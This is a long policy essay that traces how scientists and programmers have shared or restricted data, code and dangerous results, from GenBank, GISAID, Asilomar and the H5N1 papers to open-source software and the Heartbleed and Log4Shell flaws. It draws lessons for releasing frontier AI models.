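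DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and weights in 2021, and other scientists adapted them to design proteins and to predict how proteins bind to one another. Two of the model's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This time DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, released no code. Scientists could use the model only through a website, which limited them to non-commercial work and ten predictions a day.

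Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested to the journal in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The website did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outside researchers could not test one of the paper's central claims. The paper included pseudocode, an outline of the program in ordinary language and symbols, but the signatories estimated that turning it into working software would take months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to a company getting the prestige of a scientific paper for what they considered an announcement fit for its own website.

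*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal allows exceptions to its code-sharing policy and considers factors including biosecurity (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* points out that DeepMind itself had never explicitly given biosecurity as its reason for withholding the code. Commercial interest is at least as good an explanation, since Isomorphic Labs wanted to use the model to find drugs.

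After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The letter eventually drew more than 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. DeepMind kept its promise on 11 November 2024, releasing the code for non-commercial use only. Goddard (2024) told colleagues in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* that anyone who wanted the weights had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval.

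Drug companies still could not use it, but other developers were already building substitutes. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a similar model, Boltz-1, that same month with open weights and training code. OpenFold, a consortium that includes companies, followed with OpenFold3 in October 2025 (Science News, *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*). These groups could train their own versions because the PDB was open to them too. DeepMind's secrecy therefore gave it a fairly short lead, much as it had for the codebreakers at GCHQ. An outsider copying a frontier language model would have to find much of the training data as well as the chips.

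### GenBank and unrestricted reuse

Most of the protein sequences that AlphaFold compares were translated by computer from gene sequences in GenBank and its partner databases. NIH set up GenBank in 1982 at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, whose bidders had promised not to restrict redistribution of the data. NIH had also considered a bid from Margaret Dayhoff, a pioneer of sequence collections, whose group restricted redistribution of its data.

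GenBank's staff originally copied sequences out of printed papers, but they fell behind as sequencing became faster. In the late 1980s journals began to require authors to submit sequences directly and print the accession number that identifies the database entry. GenBank exchanges new records every day with a European database and a Japanese one, so a sequence deposited with any of them is soon available from all three. Anyone may copy, analyse or redistribute the records, or sell products based on them, without a licence. The Human Genome Project went further with its Bermuda Principles, which called for sequences to be released within a day.

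Depositors get no control in return, and the expectation that other scientists will cite them is only a custom. This works reasonably well when a sequence appears alongside a paper, because the paper brings its authors credit. But in an epidemic, other people need the sequence long before any paper is ready.

### Why influenza researchers wanted terms of use

When H5N1 bird flu spread in the mid-2000s, some laboratories kept virus sequences to themselves or put them in a database that only a small group could access. Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

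In 2006, more than 70 people signed a letter proposing a new system for sharing data. GISAID grew out of that letter and opened in 2008 (Shu and McCauley, 2017, *GISAID*). Its users must identify themselves and accept an access agreement. According to *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*, the agreement protects the providers' ownership of their data but makes the data free to use, provided that users acknowledge the source and, where appropriate, involve the providers in the research. A laboratory can therefore release a sequence before it publishes and still expect some credit. *Data, disease and diplomacy* describes early legal disputes over GISAID's database contract and over American public money that had passed through the WHO.

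During the COVID-19 pandemic, GISAID became the main collection of coronavirus genomes, with more than 15 million by 2023. Health agencies used it to track new variants, and vaccine makers used it to decide when to update their vaccines. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa uploaded the first genomes of the Omicron variant in November 2021. Within days, many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa, which gave other governments a reason to hesitate before sharing similar findings.

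Hundreds of scientists signed an open letter in early 2021 asking colleagues to put coronavirus genomes in GenBank or its partners as well as in GISAID. GISAID's terms forbid users to pass the sequences on, so a scientist who publishes an analysis can't publish the data behind it. Defenders of GISAID replied that laboratories in poorer countries would share less if better-equipped groups could publish first. They may well be right, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle it, and many laboratories might have shared during the emergency under almost any terms.

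Complaints about GISAID's management are harder to answer. In March 2023, several scientists analysed genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases, which Chinese researchers had uploaded to GISAID. GISAID accused the scientists of breaking its terms, which they denied, and briefly suspended their access. The following month, the journal *Science* reported that other researchers had also lost access without a clear explanation and that outsiders could not tell who made such decisions. GISAID's terms protected contributors, but they also gave whoever ran the database power over the scientists who depended on it.

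### Limits on who may use human data, 2025 and 2026

Records about people have never been as open as protein structures. NIH keeps genetic and medical records in controlled-access repositories, where staff review each request. Since 4 April 2025 it has barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using them. NIH's notice of the ban, *Implementation Update* (2025), cites security rules on Americans' sensitive data. The ban depends on where an institution is located, so it does not by itself exclude a Chinese citizen who works at an American university. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was also ending projects already under way in those countries (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The Straits Times' *China races to build massive biobanks* counts 21 affected datasets, including a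 cancer collection that had contributed to at least 17,000 papers.

NIH extended the restrictions over the following year. From 24 October 2025 it banned most sharing of American blood and tissue samples with the same countries, according to UCSF's *NIH Policy on Enhancing Security Measures for Human Biospecimens (NOT-OD-25-160)*. In December, NIH (2025) proposed access controls for several kinds of human data, including genomic data, personal health data and images of the face, unless the law provided for open sharing, or participants had explicitly agreed to it and the risk was very low. The proposal was open for comment until March 2026. Under NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), people who build software for the repositories get access for two years at a time. They must report a data breach within 24 hours, and NIH can end their access without giving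 a reason.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) forbids researchers to share generative models trained on human genomic data from the controlled repositories, or the models' parameters. A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, so publishing its parameters could expose the people whose records were used to train it.

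The controls also burden permitted users. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) describes a neuroscientist in Kentucky who went to download data on adolescent brain development and found he first had to meet a demanding federal security standard.

An incident at UK Biobank, Britain's largest health database, showed why officials worry. UK Biobank holds health and genetic data from 500,000 volunteers and shares them with approved researchers worldwide. In April 2026 it found three listings on Chinese shopping sites that appeared to offer its data, at least one of them covering all the volunteers. In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) said that the data did not include names or addresses and that the platform believed nobody had bought them. UK Biobank cut off the institutions it identified as the source and suspended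 downloads. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) reports that by June it was trying to recall data that researchers had already downloaded and to get assurances that they had deleted their copies. It cannot inspect every disk to confirm the deletions.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the case that checking applicants before granting access is not enough and that oversight has to continue afterwards. UK Biobank appears to have accepted part of this. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that UK Biobank would reopen in phases, check researchers and institutions more thoroughly and actively look for violations.

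Other institutions are moving the same way. In July 2026, the British government issued guidance on how holders of genomic data it funds should handle requests, including those from abroad. In October, the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a review of data sharing with certain countries, as Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reported. China tightened its rules on human genetic material in November, according to the state-run Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity* (2026).

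### What could make an AI developer deposit its work

Journals could make deposit compulsory because structural biologists needed to publish in them. Depositors also benefited from the shared data, since crystallographers often start from a known structure when they solve a new one. An AI company earns its money from customers and can announce a model on its own website, so journals have little leverage over it. The company behind AlphaFold 3 did want a paper in *Nature*, but the editors still made an exception for it. Public pressure then led to a release, though only for academic use.

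Governments have more leverage, because they can attach conditions to selling a product. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation that regulators can demand, with an exemption from this second requirement for some open-source models. This is probably the closest thing frontier AI has to compulsory deposit, though it covers documents about the model and not its weights.

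Forcing companies to deposit their weights in a public archive would also create a problem that the PDB never had. Someone who downloads a protein structure can do little harm with it, and the archive can correct a faulty entry for later users. With model weights, as with UK Biobank's files, nobody can be sure of recalling every copy. A restricted archive would reduce this risk, but its managers would have to decide who gets access, and GISAID caused much resentment by not explaining such decisions.

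CASP may be easier to copy than the archives, because a company can enter a blind test without giving anyone its weights. CASP's organisers got the hidden answers almost free, from experimenters who were going to solve those structures anyway. Anyone running a similar contest for frontier AI would have to pay people to keep writing new questions, and hide those questions from the companies until the test.

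## Genetic engineering and pathogen research since 1974: pauses, redaction and controlled data

Protein structures are harmless to almost everyone, but a few biological results could help someone make a disease more dangerous. Biologists have argued since 1974 about whether to do the experiments that produce such results and whether to publish what they find. They have sometimes agreed to pause work before it began, but have had much less success in withholding results that already existed.

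### The moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed one such experiment with a tumour virus because colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might infect people. In spring 1974 he and several others met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to discuss the wider risk. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, quotes one of them, David Baltimore, who recalled that even simple scenarios on paper were frightening enough that the group did not want certain experiments done at all.

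The group published a letter in three leading journals asking biologists to voluntarily stop some kinds of recombinant DNA work. This went further than Szilard's appeal to physicists, which concerned only publication. No violation of the moratorium is known. One reason may be that everyone stopped at once, so nobody fell behind competitors by stopping.

In February 1975, about 140 people, nearly all life scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how work could restart. They agreed to match containment to risk. Low-risk experiments needed only careful laboratory practice, riskier ones needed specially built rooms, and a few would be postponed. They also wanted biological barriers, meaning bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory and DNA carriers that could not move into other hosts. In *Summary Statement*, Berg ranked these barriers as the most significant way to limit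 the spread of recombinant DNA, and expected scientists to revisit the match between risk and containment as the technology improved.

In June 1976, NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded. It began relaxing them in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

### Why Asilomar has a good reputation, and what it left out

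*New report* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, introduces an investigation of whether Asilomar deserves its reputation as a case of scientists who saw a danger early and reduced it. Scientists in a competitive field did pause their work, and they resumed it under rules that most of them accepted. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the work that the guidelines covered. But if the experiments were mostly harmless, the same might have been true without any precautions, so the scientists' compliance is better evidence of success than the absence of a known epidemic.

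Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who recalled that the Asilomar meeting handled some basic questions in great disorder and did not confront others. Kourilsky also saw no way to learn the size of the hazard without doing experiments, which meant taking some risk.

The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. The treaty banning them came into force a month after the meeting, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. Commercial interests also got little attention. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of its inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, although many chose to follow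 them.

The public was also largely absent. On the evening that officials announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, opened a hearing on whether his city should allow the research. A review board that included citizens without scientific training then met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. In February 1977 the city council unanimously adopted rules stricter than NIH's, with a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit this process with building the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. Clear rules may well have reassured companies, but Harvard and MIT also attracted them. Outside scrutiny at least did not drive the industry away.

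### Mousepox in 2001 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005

The NIH guidelines told scientists how to do an experiment safely. They gave no help with a result that might be dangerous to publish.

Australian researchers faced that problem in 2001. They had altered a mousepox virus, hoping to control pests by making mice infertile, and found that it killed mice, including some they had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but the virus is related to smallpox. The researchers consulted officials and then published in the *Journal of Virology*. They wanted to warn others and thought earlier papers already pointed towards the result. Critics answered that a warning did not have to include the methods.

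Later that year, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and officials and editors began to take such disputes more seriously. In 2003 a group of editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, said they would sometimes ask authors to change a paper, or refuse to print it, if its possible harm outweighed its benefits. The American government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could give advice but not stop anyone from publishing.

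The board's first test came in October 2005. American scientists had finished sequencing the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, and had rebuilt it in a high-security laboratory. The health secretary asked the board to examine the paper on the rebuilt virus just before *Science* was due to print it. After a hurried discussion, the members unanimously supported publication and asked for added text on the benefits to public health. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said afterwards that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

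The virus's gene sequences went into GenBank, where anyone could copy them. The virus already existed when the technologists Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil protested in the *New York Times* that the government had released the design of a weapon. Defenders of publication replied that researchers needed the sequence to develop vaccines and drugs, and that most people now had some immunity because related viruses had circulated since 1918.

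### The H5N1 papers and the advice to redact

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. In autumn 2011 two groups with NIH funding submitted papers on altered forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a model for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

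In December the NSABB advised both journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The American government said it would look for a way to give those details to people who needed them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, and the pause eventually lasted a year.

Supporters of redaction argued that most readers had no use for the details and that a mistaken release would be permanent. But laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks wanted to know which changes to look for in the viruses they collected. The WHO also warned, in a statement of 30 December 2011 listed in the National Academies' *Official Statements*, that the research could undermine a new international agreement on preparing for pandemics. That agreement followed Indonesia's refusal to send virus samples,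 and countries that supply viruses might stop if others kept the findings from them.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed its advice. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further review and revision.

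Since December, the researchers had clarified their results, and the risk now looked smaller than early press reports had suggested. Kawaoka's virus, for example, spread between ferrets but killed none of them, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NIH Statement* (2012) reports that the board also considered unpublished data on the spread of disease and relevant security information. Kawaoka told Scientific American, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, that members had come to understand the work's value for public health, because viruses already in circulation were only a few mutations away from the property he had studied. The WHO had by then advised full publication of both papers.

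In a leaked letter, Michael Osterholm, one of the six board members who opposed publishing Fouchier's findings in full, accused government officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse its position. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* also reports that the board wanted some additional information kept out of the paper because someone could misuse it directly. The new evidence gave the members good reasons to change their minds, but Osterholm's charge matters because the government had both paid for the research and organised the meeting.

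The board had also lost its middle option of sharing the details only with selected people, because nobody had built a system for doing so. Since 1985, American policy had left federally funded basic research unrestricted unless the government classified it. Classification would have kept the details from many of the foreign laboratories that needed them most. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export that needed a licence, so Dutch rules applied as well as American ones. Someone would also have had to decide which laboratories qualified and trust all their staff with the file.

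Experts at a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could settle these questions quickly enough for the two papers, though they thought such a system might be useful later. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### From the funding pause of 2014 to the ban of 2026

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the American government issued a policy for reviewing certain dual-use projects while they were under way, but it covered only fifteen pathogens and toxins. In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous or better at spreading. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research.

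The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby tried to put a number on the risk. They estimated that each year of such work in one high-security laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying the chance by the possible deaths gave an expected toll:

- low estimate: 0.0001 × 20 million = 2,000 deaths
- high estimate: 0.001 × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million deaths

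Fouchier calculated a risk many orders of magnitude smaller, largely because he gave much more weight to his laboratory's precautions. The estimates are too far apart to help much in settling the dispute, but comparing them shows which assumptions the two sides would have to test.

NIH exempted several projects from the pause and lifted it in December 2017, when the health department began to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. Very few went through that review. In 2024, a broader policy combined the separate rules for dual-use research and for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that directed officials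 to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The unproven suspicion that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory had added to the political pressure.

The officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

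The new policy bans federal funding for experiments that aim at or substantially risk any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent spread more easily and bringing back an extinct one, so the government could no longer fund a project like the 1918 flu reconstruction. Projects that might come close to the ban's limits need a recommendation from a new independent review body. Researchers must assess the risk before they apply, and their plans can include warning journals before they submit a paper. If a project unexpectedly falls under the ban, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. This rule would suit a surprise like the mousepox result, which a review of the original proposal would probably have missed.

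These rules move the decision to a much earlier stage than in 2005 or 2011, but they are hard to interpret. The government bans the research outright, yet in a footnote it tells reviewers to weigh the research's possible contribution to vaccines and treatments. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to an article republished by the Chinese news site Huxiu. In the same article, the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

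The suspension has already affected research that looks unlike the H5N1 experiments. Huxiu's article counts 40 projects paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. NIH's guidance was due in mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed none on 24 November 2026.

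NIH is also replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biological hazards, whether or not they involve recombinant DNA, and would cut paperwork for low-risk work. Comments closed in October. Under separate rules, researchers with NIH funding must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting in July 2027. Screening can still help after a dangerous sequence becomes public, because most people who want to use the sequence must first get someone to make the DNA.

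### Leaving viruses out of a model's training data

Biologists have recently begun to withhold data from AI models as well as from readers. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in February 2025, learned patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers published the weights, code and training data, but before training they had removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The remaining training data contained more than nine trillion letters of DNA.

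The exclusion worked at first, since the developers found that Evo 2 performed poorly on human viruses. But anyone can train an open-weight model further, and other researchers have since shown that training on public virus data restores some of the missing ability. The excluded genomes remained publicly available in GenBank and similar archives.

Excluding data from training has had more lasting effects in some language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with about seven billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities and resisted substantial retraining on the missing material. They could still use such information if a prompt contained it, so the filter offers less protection when a model can search the web. Both results suggest that exclusion works best for knowledge that is hard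 to find elsewhere.

For that reason, some proposals focus on data that scientists have not yet produced or published. In early 2026, researchers proposed "biosecurity data levels" in *Science*, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay open. Access would be tighter for the small share from which a model could learn how changes to a virus alter what it does, and users of the most sensitive data would have to work on secure computers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, has proposed similar grades of access for biological AI tools themselves.

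Graded access would provide the middle option that the NSABB lacked in 2012, but its managers would have to decide who qualifies, as the managers of GISAID and UK Biobank do. The definition of sensitive data would need to be narrow enough to avoid slowing vaccine research but broad enough to cover data that later prove dangerous.

Scientists have already used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses do not infect people, but *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, treats the work as a warning. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of the problem, recommends several layers of protection. The American policy of July 2026 does not prohibit purely computational work, including design, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. It applies in full once someone plans to make the agent.

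### Why restraint is harder for AI developers

The biologists who paused in 1974 and 2012 worked in small fields. A few dozen influenza researchers could stop most of the relevant experiments by signing a letter. Few organisations can train frontier AI models, so a pause among them would also need few signatures. But those organisations compete for customers and investors, some of them in rival countries, and they would lose more by pausing than a few months' priority on a paper. Once a model's weights are public, many more groups can modify it, and a letter could not reach all of them.

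Biologists also depended on NIH grants, so NIH could enforce its guidelines. Under the 2026 policy, violators can lose federal funding for life sciences research for up to five years, but the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop dangerous gain-of-function work that is privately funded. Most frontier AI development is already privately funded, so governments would need other leverage, such as conditions on sales.

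The disputes of 2001, 2005 and 2011 all began after the experiments had ended, when the researchers wanted credit and the reviewers had only weeks to decide. An AI company that first discusses release after training a model will face similar pressure, since it has already spent the money. It could commit before training to tests the model must pass, but nobody can fully predict what a model will be able to do. The Australian researchers did not foresee their result either.

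An AI developer that keeps its model's weights private can let people use the model and withdraw their access later. The H5N1 researchers lacked this option, because a virologist who had read their methods would still know them.

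## Free and open-source software since 1983: how it works, who pays and where it fails

Free and open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. Programmers, like virologists, cannot take back what they have published, but they can release a repaired version for users to install, and open-source software depends on this. Strangers have cooperated on some of the world's most widely used programs, though companies now pay for much of the work. Serious flaws have also gone unnoticed in public code for years.

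### Licences that keep code free

In September 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, announced GNU, an operating system that everyone would be free to use and change. Software companies had begun to sell programs without the source code, so buyers could not repair or adapt them. Stallman published the GNU General Public License (GPL) in 1989 to stop anyone from doing the same with GNU.

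The GPL relies on copyright law, which normally bars people from copying or changing a program without the copyright holder's permission. The GPL gives everyone that permission, but anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its source code and give recipients the same rights. A company can therefore change a GPL program for internal use and keep the changes secret. If it sells the changed program, its customers can copy the improvements and pass them on.

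By 1991 GNU had most of the parts of an operating system but no working kernel, the core program that divides the processor, memory and devices among other programs. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, announced one that August and called it Linux. At first he did not let anyone charge for copies, but in 1992 he adopted the GPL, which allowed companies to sell Linux as long as they passed on the source code. New kernel code must still have a licence compatible with the GPL, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction*.

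The Apache web server began in 1995, when website administrators combined their fixes to a web server program built at a university, whose main author had left. Apache has a permissive licence, which lets a company put the code into a closed product without publishing its changes. Apache thrived without a rule like the GPL's, so such a rule can't be essential to success.

The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, promoted the name "open source" because its supporters thought "free software" put businesses off. Both kinds of licence can meet its definition, but not if they exclude a person or a field of use. A programmer can't, for example, call a program open source and forbid its use in weapons. The rule causes few problems for a web server, but it conflicts with the limits on use that some AI developers write into their licences.

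### From a proposed change to a Linux release

The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes how developers contribute changes to Linux. An engineer who wants Linux to support a new wireless card, for example, writes the code and sends it to a mailing list as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. Other developers raise objections, and she revises it. Once the maintainer responsible for wireless devices is satisfied, he adds the patch to his own copy of the kernel, and the networking maintainers later take it into theirs. The patch also goes into linux-next, a trial version that combines pending changes from the whole project and shows whether they clash.

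Every two or three months, Torvalds opens a "merge window" of about two weeks, when he merges changes that senior maintainers have collected. Only he can add code to the official version of Linux, but he mostly trusts the maintainers' choices. Of more than 9,500 patches in one release from 2011, he picked 112 himself. For six to ten weeks after the window closes, he accepts little except fixes and publishes a test version about once a week. If the new code breaks a machine that used to work, the developers will probably remove it. After the release, another team distributes fixes.

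The engineer can do all this without understanding most of the kernel, because its parts interact through agreed interfaces. She needs only an ordinary computer and free tools such as git, which Torvalds wrote in 2005 to keep track of changes. Git records who made each change, and maintainers can usually undo one without losing later work. This makes a stranger's mistake easy to correct, so maintainers can accept code from people they have never met. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports that 2,141 developers contributed to the latest Linux release as of February 2026, 333 of them for the first time.

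AI models lack some of these advantages. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that volunteers with ordinary hardware can contribute little to developing a large model. A model's weights also don't divide neatly into a wireless part and a file-storage part. If two groups retrain separate copies of a model, no method of combining their improvements is as dependable as merging two patches.

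### Why people contribute, and who pays them

American copyright law has covered software since 1980, so programmers could sell copies much as musicians do. Yuri Takhteyev of the University of California, Berkeley, treats their decision to give so much away as an economic puzzle. In "Some Simple Economics of Open Source" (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole proposed that contributors gain a reputation that can bring them a better job or investors for a company. An employer can rarely inspect the code an applicant wrote for another company, but anyone can read a contribution to Linux and see who made it. Scientists get similar credit for publishing. Lerner and Tirole's explanation also suggests that projects will have trouble finding people for work that few outsiders notice, such as checking old code.

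Many contributors also use the software themselves. Apache's founders, for example, ran websites and needed a working server. They had a selfish reason to share their fixes, because someone who keeps a change private has to reapply it to every new version. Once a change is in the official Linux kernel, developers who alter the surrounding code also update that change to match.

Companies often profit from open-source software by selling a complement, a product that is more valuable when people use the software with it. Intel, for instance, can sell more processors if a good free operating system runs on them. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) found that companies earn money from related products and save on development because outsiders do some of the work. Other companies want to weaken a supplier. One company in *What to share, when,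 and where* (2022) wrote a replacement for an expensive product and released it to strengthen its position in price negotiations.

Companies can also end up competing with products built from their own code. Elastic was selling services based on its open-source search program, Elasticsearch, when Amazon began selling a version under nearly the same name (Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021). Elastic adopted a more restrictive licence for new versions in 2021, but it could not withdraw the earlier versions, which Amazon used to start a rival project.

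Most work on Linux is now paid. Corbet, who publishes counts of kernel changes on the news site LWN, linked the changes in the February 2026 release to 227 employers, led by Intel with 11.1 percent and Google with 7.7 percent. People with no employer behind their work made 3.9 percent of the changes, and he could not classify another 9.8 percent. Even if volunteers made all the unclassified changes, about 86 percent came from employees and consultants. The volunteers' share varies between releases, and LWN put it at 6.4 percent in May 2025.

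Linux is unusually well funded. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* says that about 1,500 member companies support the foundation's projects. By contrast, curl, a program that transfers data and runs on billions of devices, has one full-time developer. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, observes that open source became part of the existing economy, although some scholars once expected it to lead to a new kind. Many of the most profitable cloud companies now run on open-source software.

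### How much the code is worth

Free software has no price, so its value barely appears in economic statistics. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated it from the cost of writing the code again. *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source* explains that they counted the lines in each program, used a formula called COCOMO II to convert them into working time, and multiplied by programmers' wages. With its standard settings, the formula is:

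E = 2.94 × K^1.0997

E is the effort in person-months, and K is the program's length in thousands of lines. A program of 100,000 lines would take about 465 person-months, or $2.3 million at $5,000 per person-month.

The news site The Decoder reports that rewriting all the widely used programs once would cost $4.15 billion by this method. The researchers then used data on companies' products and websites to estimate how many companies use each program. If every company had to write the programs it uses itself, the total would be $8.8 trillion. That is about 2,100 times the first figure, so the average dollar's worth of code served about 2,100 companies. The researchers concluded that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

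That conclusion assumes that thousands of companies would each write the same program. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that someone would write it once and sell it to the rest. The study's own appendix gives a value of $177 million for that case. This seems too low, because nobody would spend billions rewriting software to earn so little. The $4.15 billion estimate is easier to defend, though it leaves out operating systems such as Linux. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) adds that counting lines of code ignores maintenance and non-technical work.

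The study also found that 5 percent of the developers, about 3,000 people, created 96 percent of the value to users. Many of these developers had worked on a large number of programs. Thousands of companies can therefore depend on code that only a few people maintain, and the three best-known security failures in open-source software all began in such projects.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor

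OpenSSL is a library of code that other programs use to encrypt traffic, including traffic for a large share of the world's websites. A version released in 2012 let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, but OpenSSL did not check that this length was correct. The flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, let an attacker send one letter, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, possibly including passwords or its secret encryption key.

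A doctoral student had written the feature, and an OpenSSL developer had reviewed it without noticing the missing check. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Two years later, Neel Mehta of Google and a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon each found the flaw. Google told OpenSSL on 1 April 2014, and the project released a fix on 7 April, the day the flaw became public. Website owners then had to install the fix and replace their keys in case someone had copied them. Two months later, the security researcher Robert Graham still counted about 300,000 vulnerable machines, according to a post cited in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*. Technology companies responded to the flaw by pledging several million dollars to OpenSSL and similar projects.

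Log4j, which volunteers maintained, records events such as failed logins in Java programs. In 2013 its developers added a feature that could fetch information from another computer when a recorded message contained an instruction to do so. An attacker could type such an instruction into a username box or a chat window, and when Log4j recorded the text, it could download and run the attacker's code. Researchers described this type of attack at a security conference in 2016, but the feature stayed in Log4j for another five years.

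Chen Zhaojun of the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, later called Log4Shell, on 24 November 2021. The maintainers released a fix on 10 December, a day after instructions for exploiting the flaw spread online. The fix was incomplete, and they issued several more that month. Many companies did not know they had Log4j, because it came inside products they had bought. An American government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

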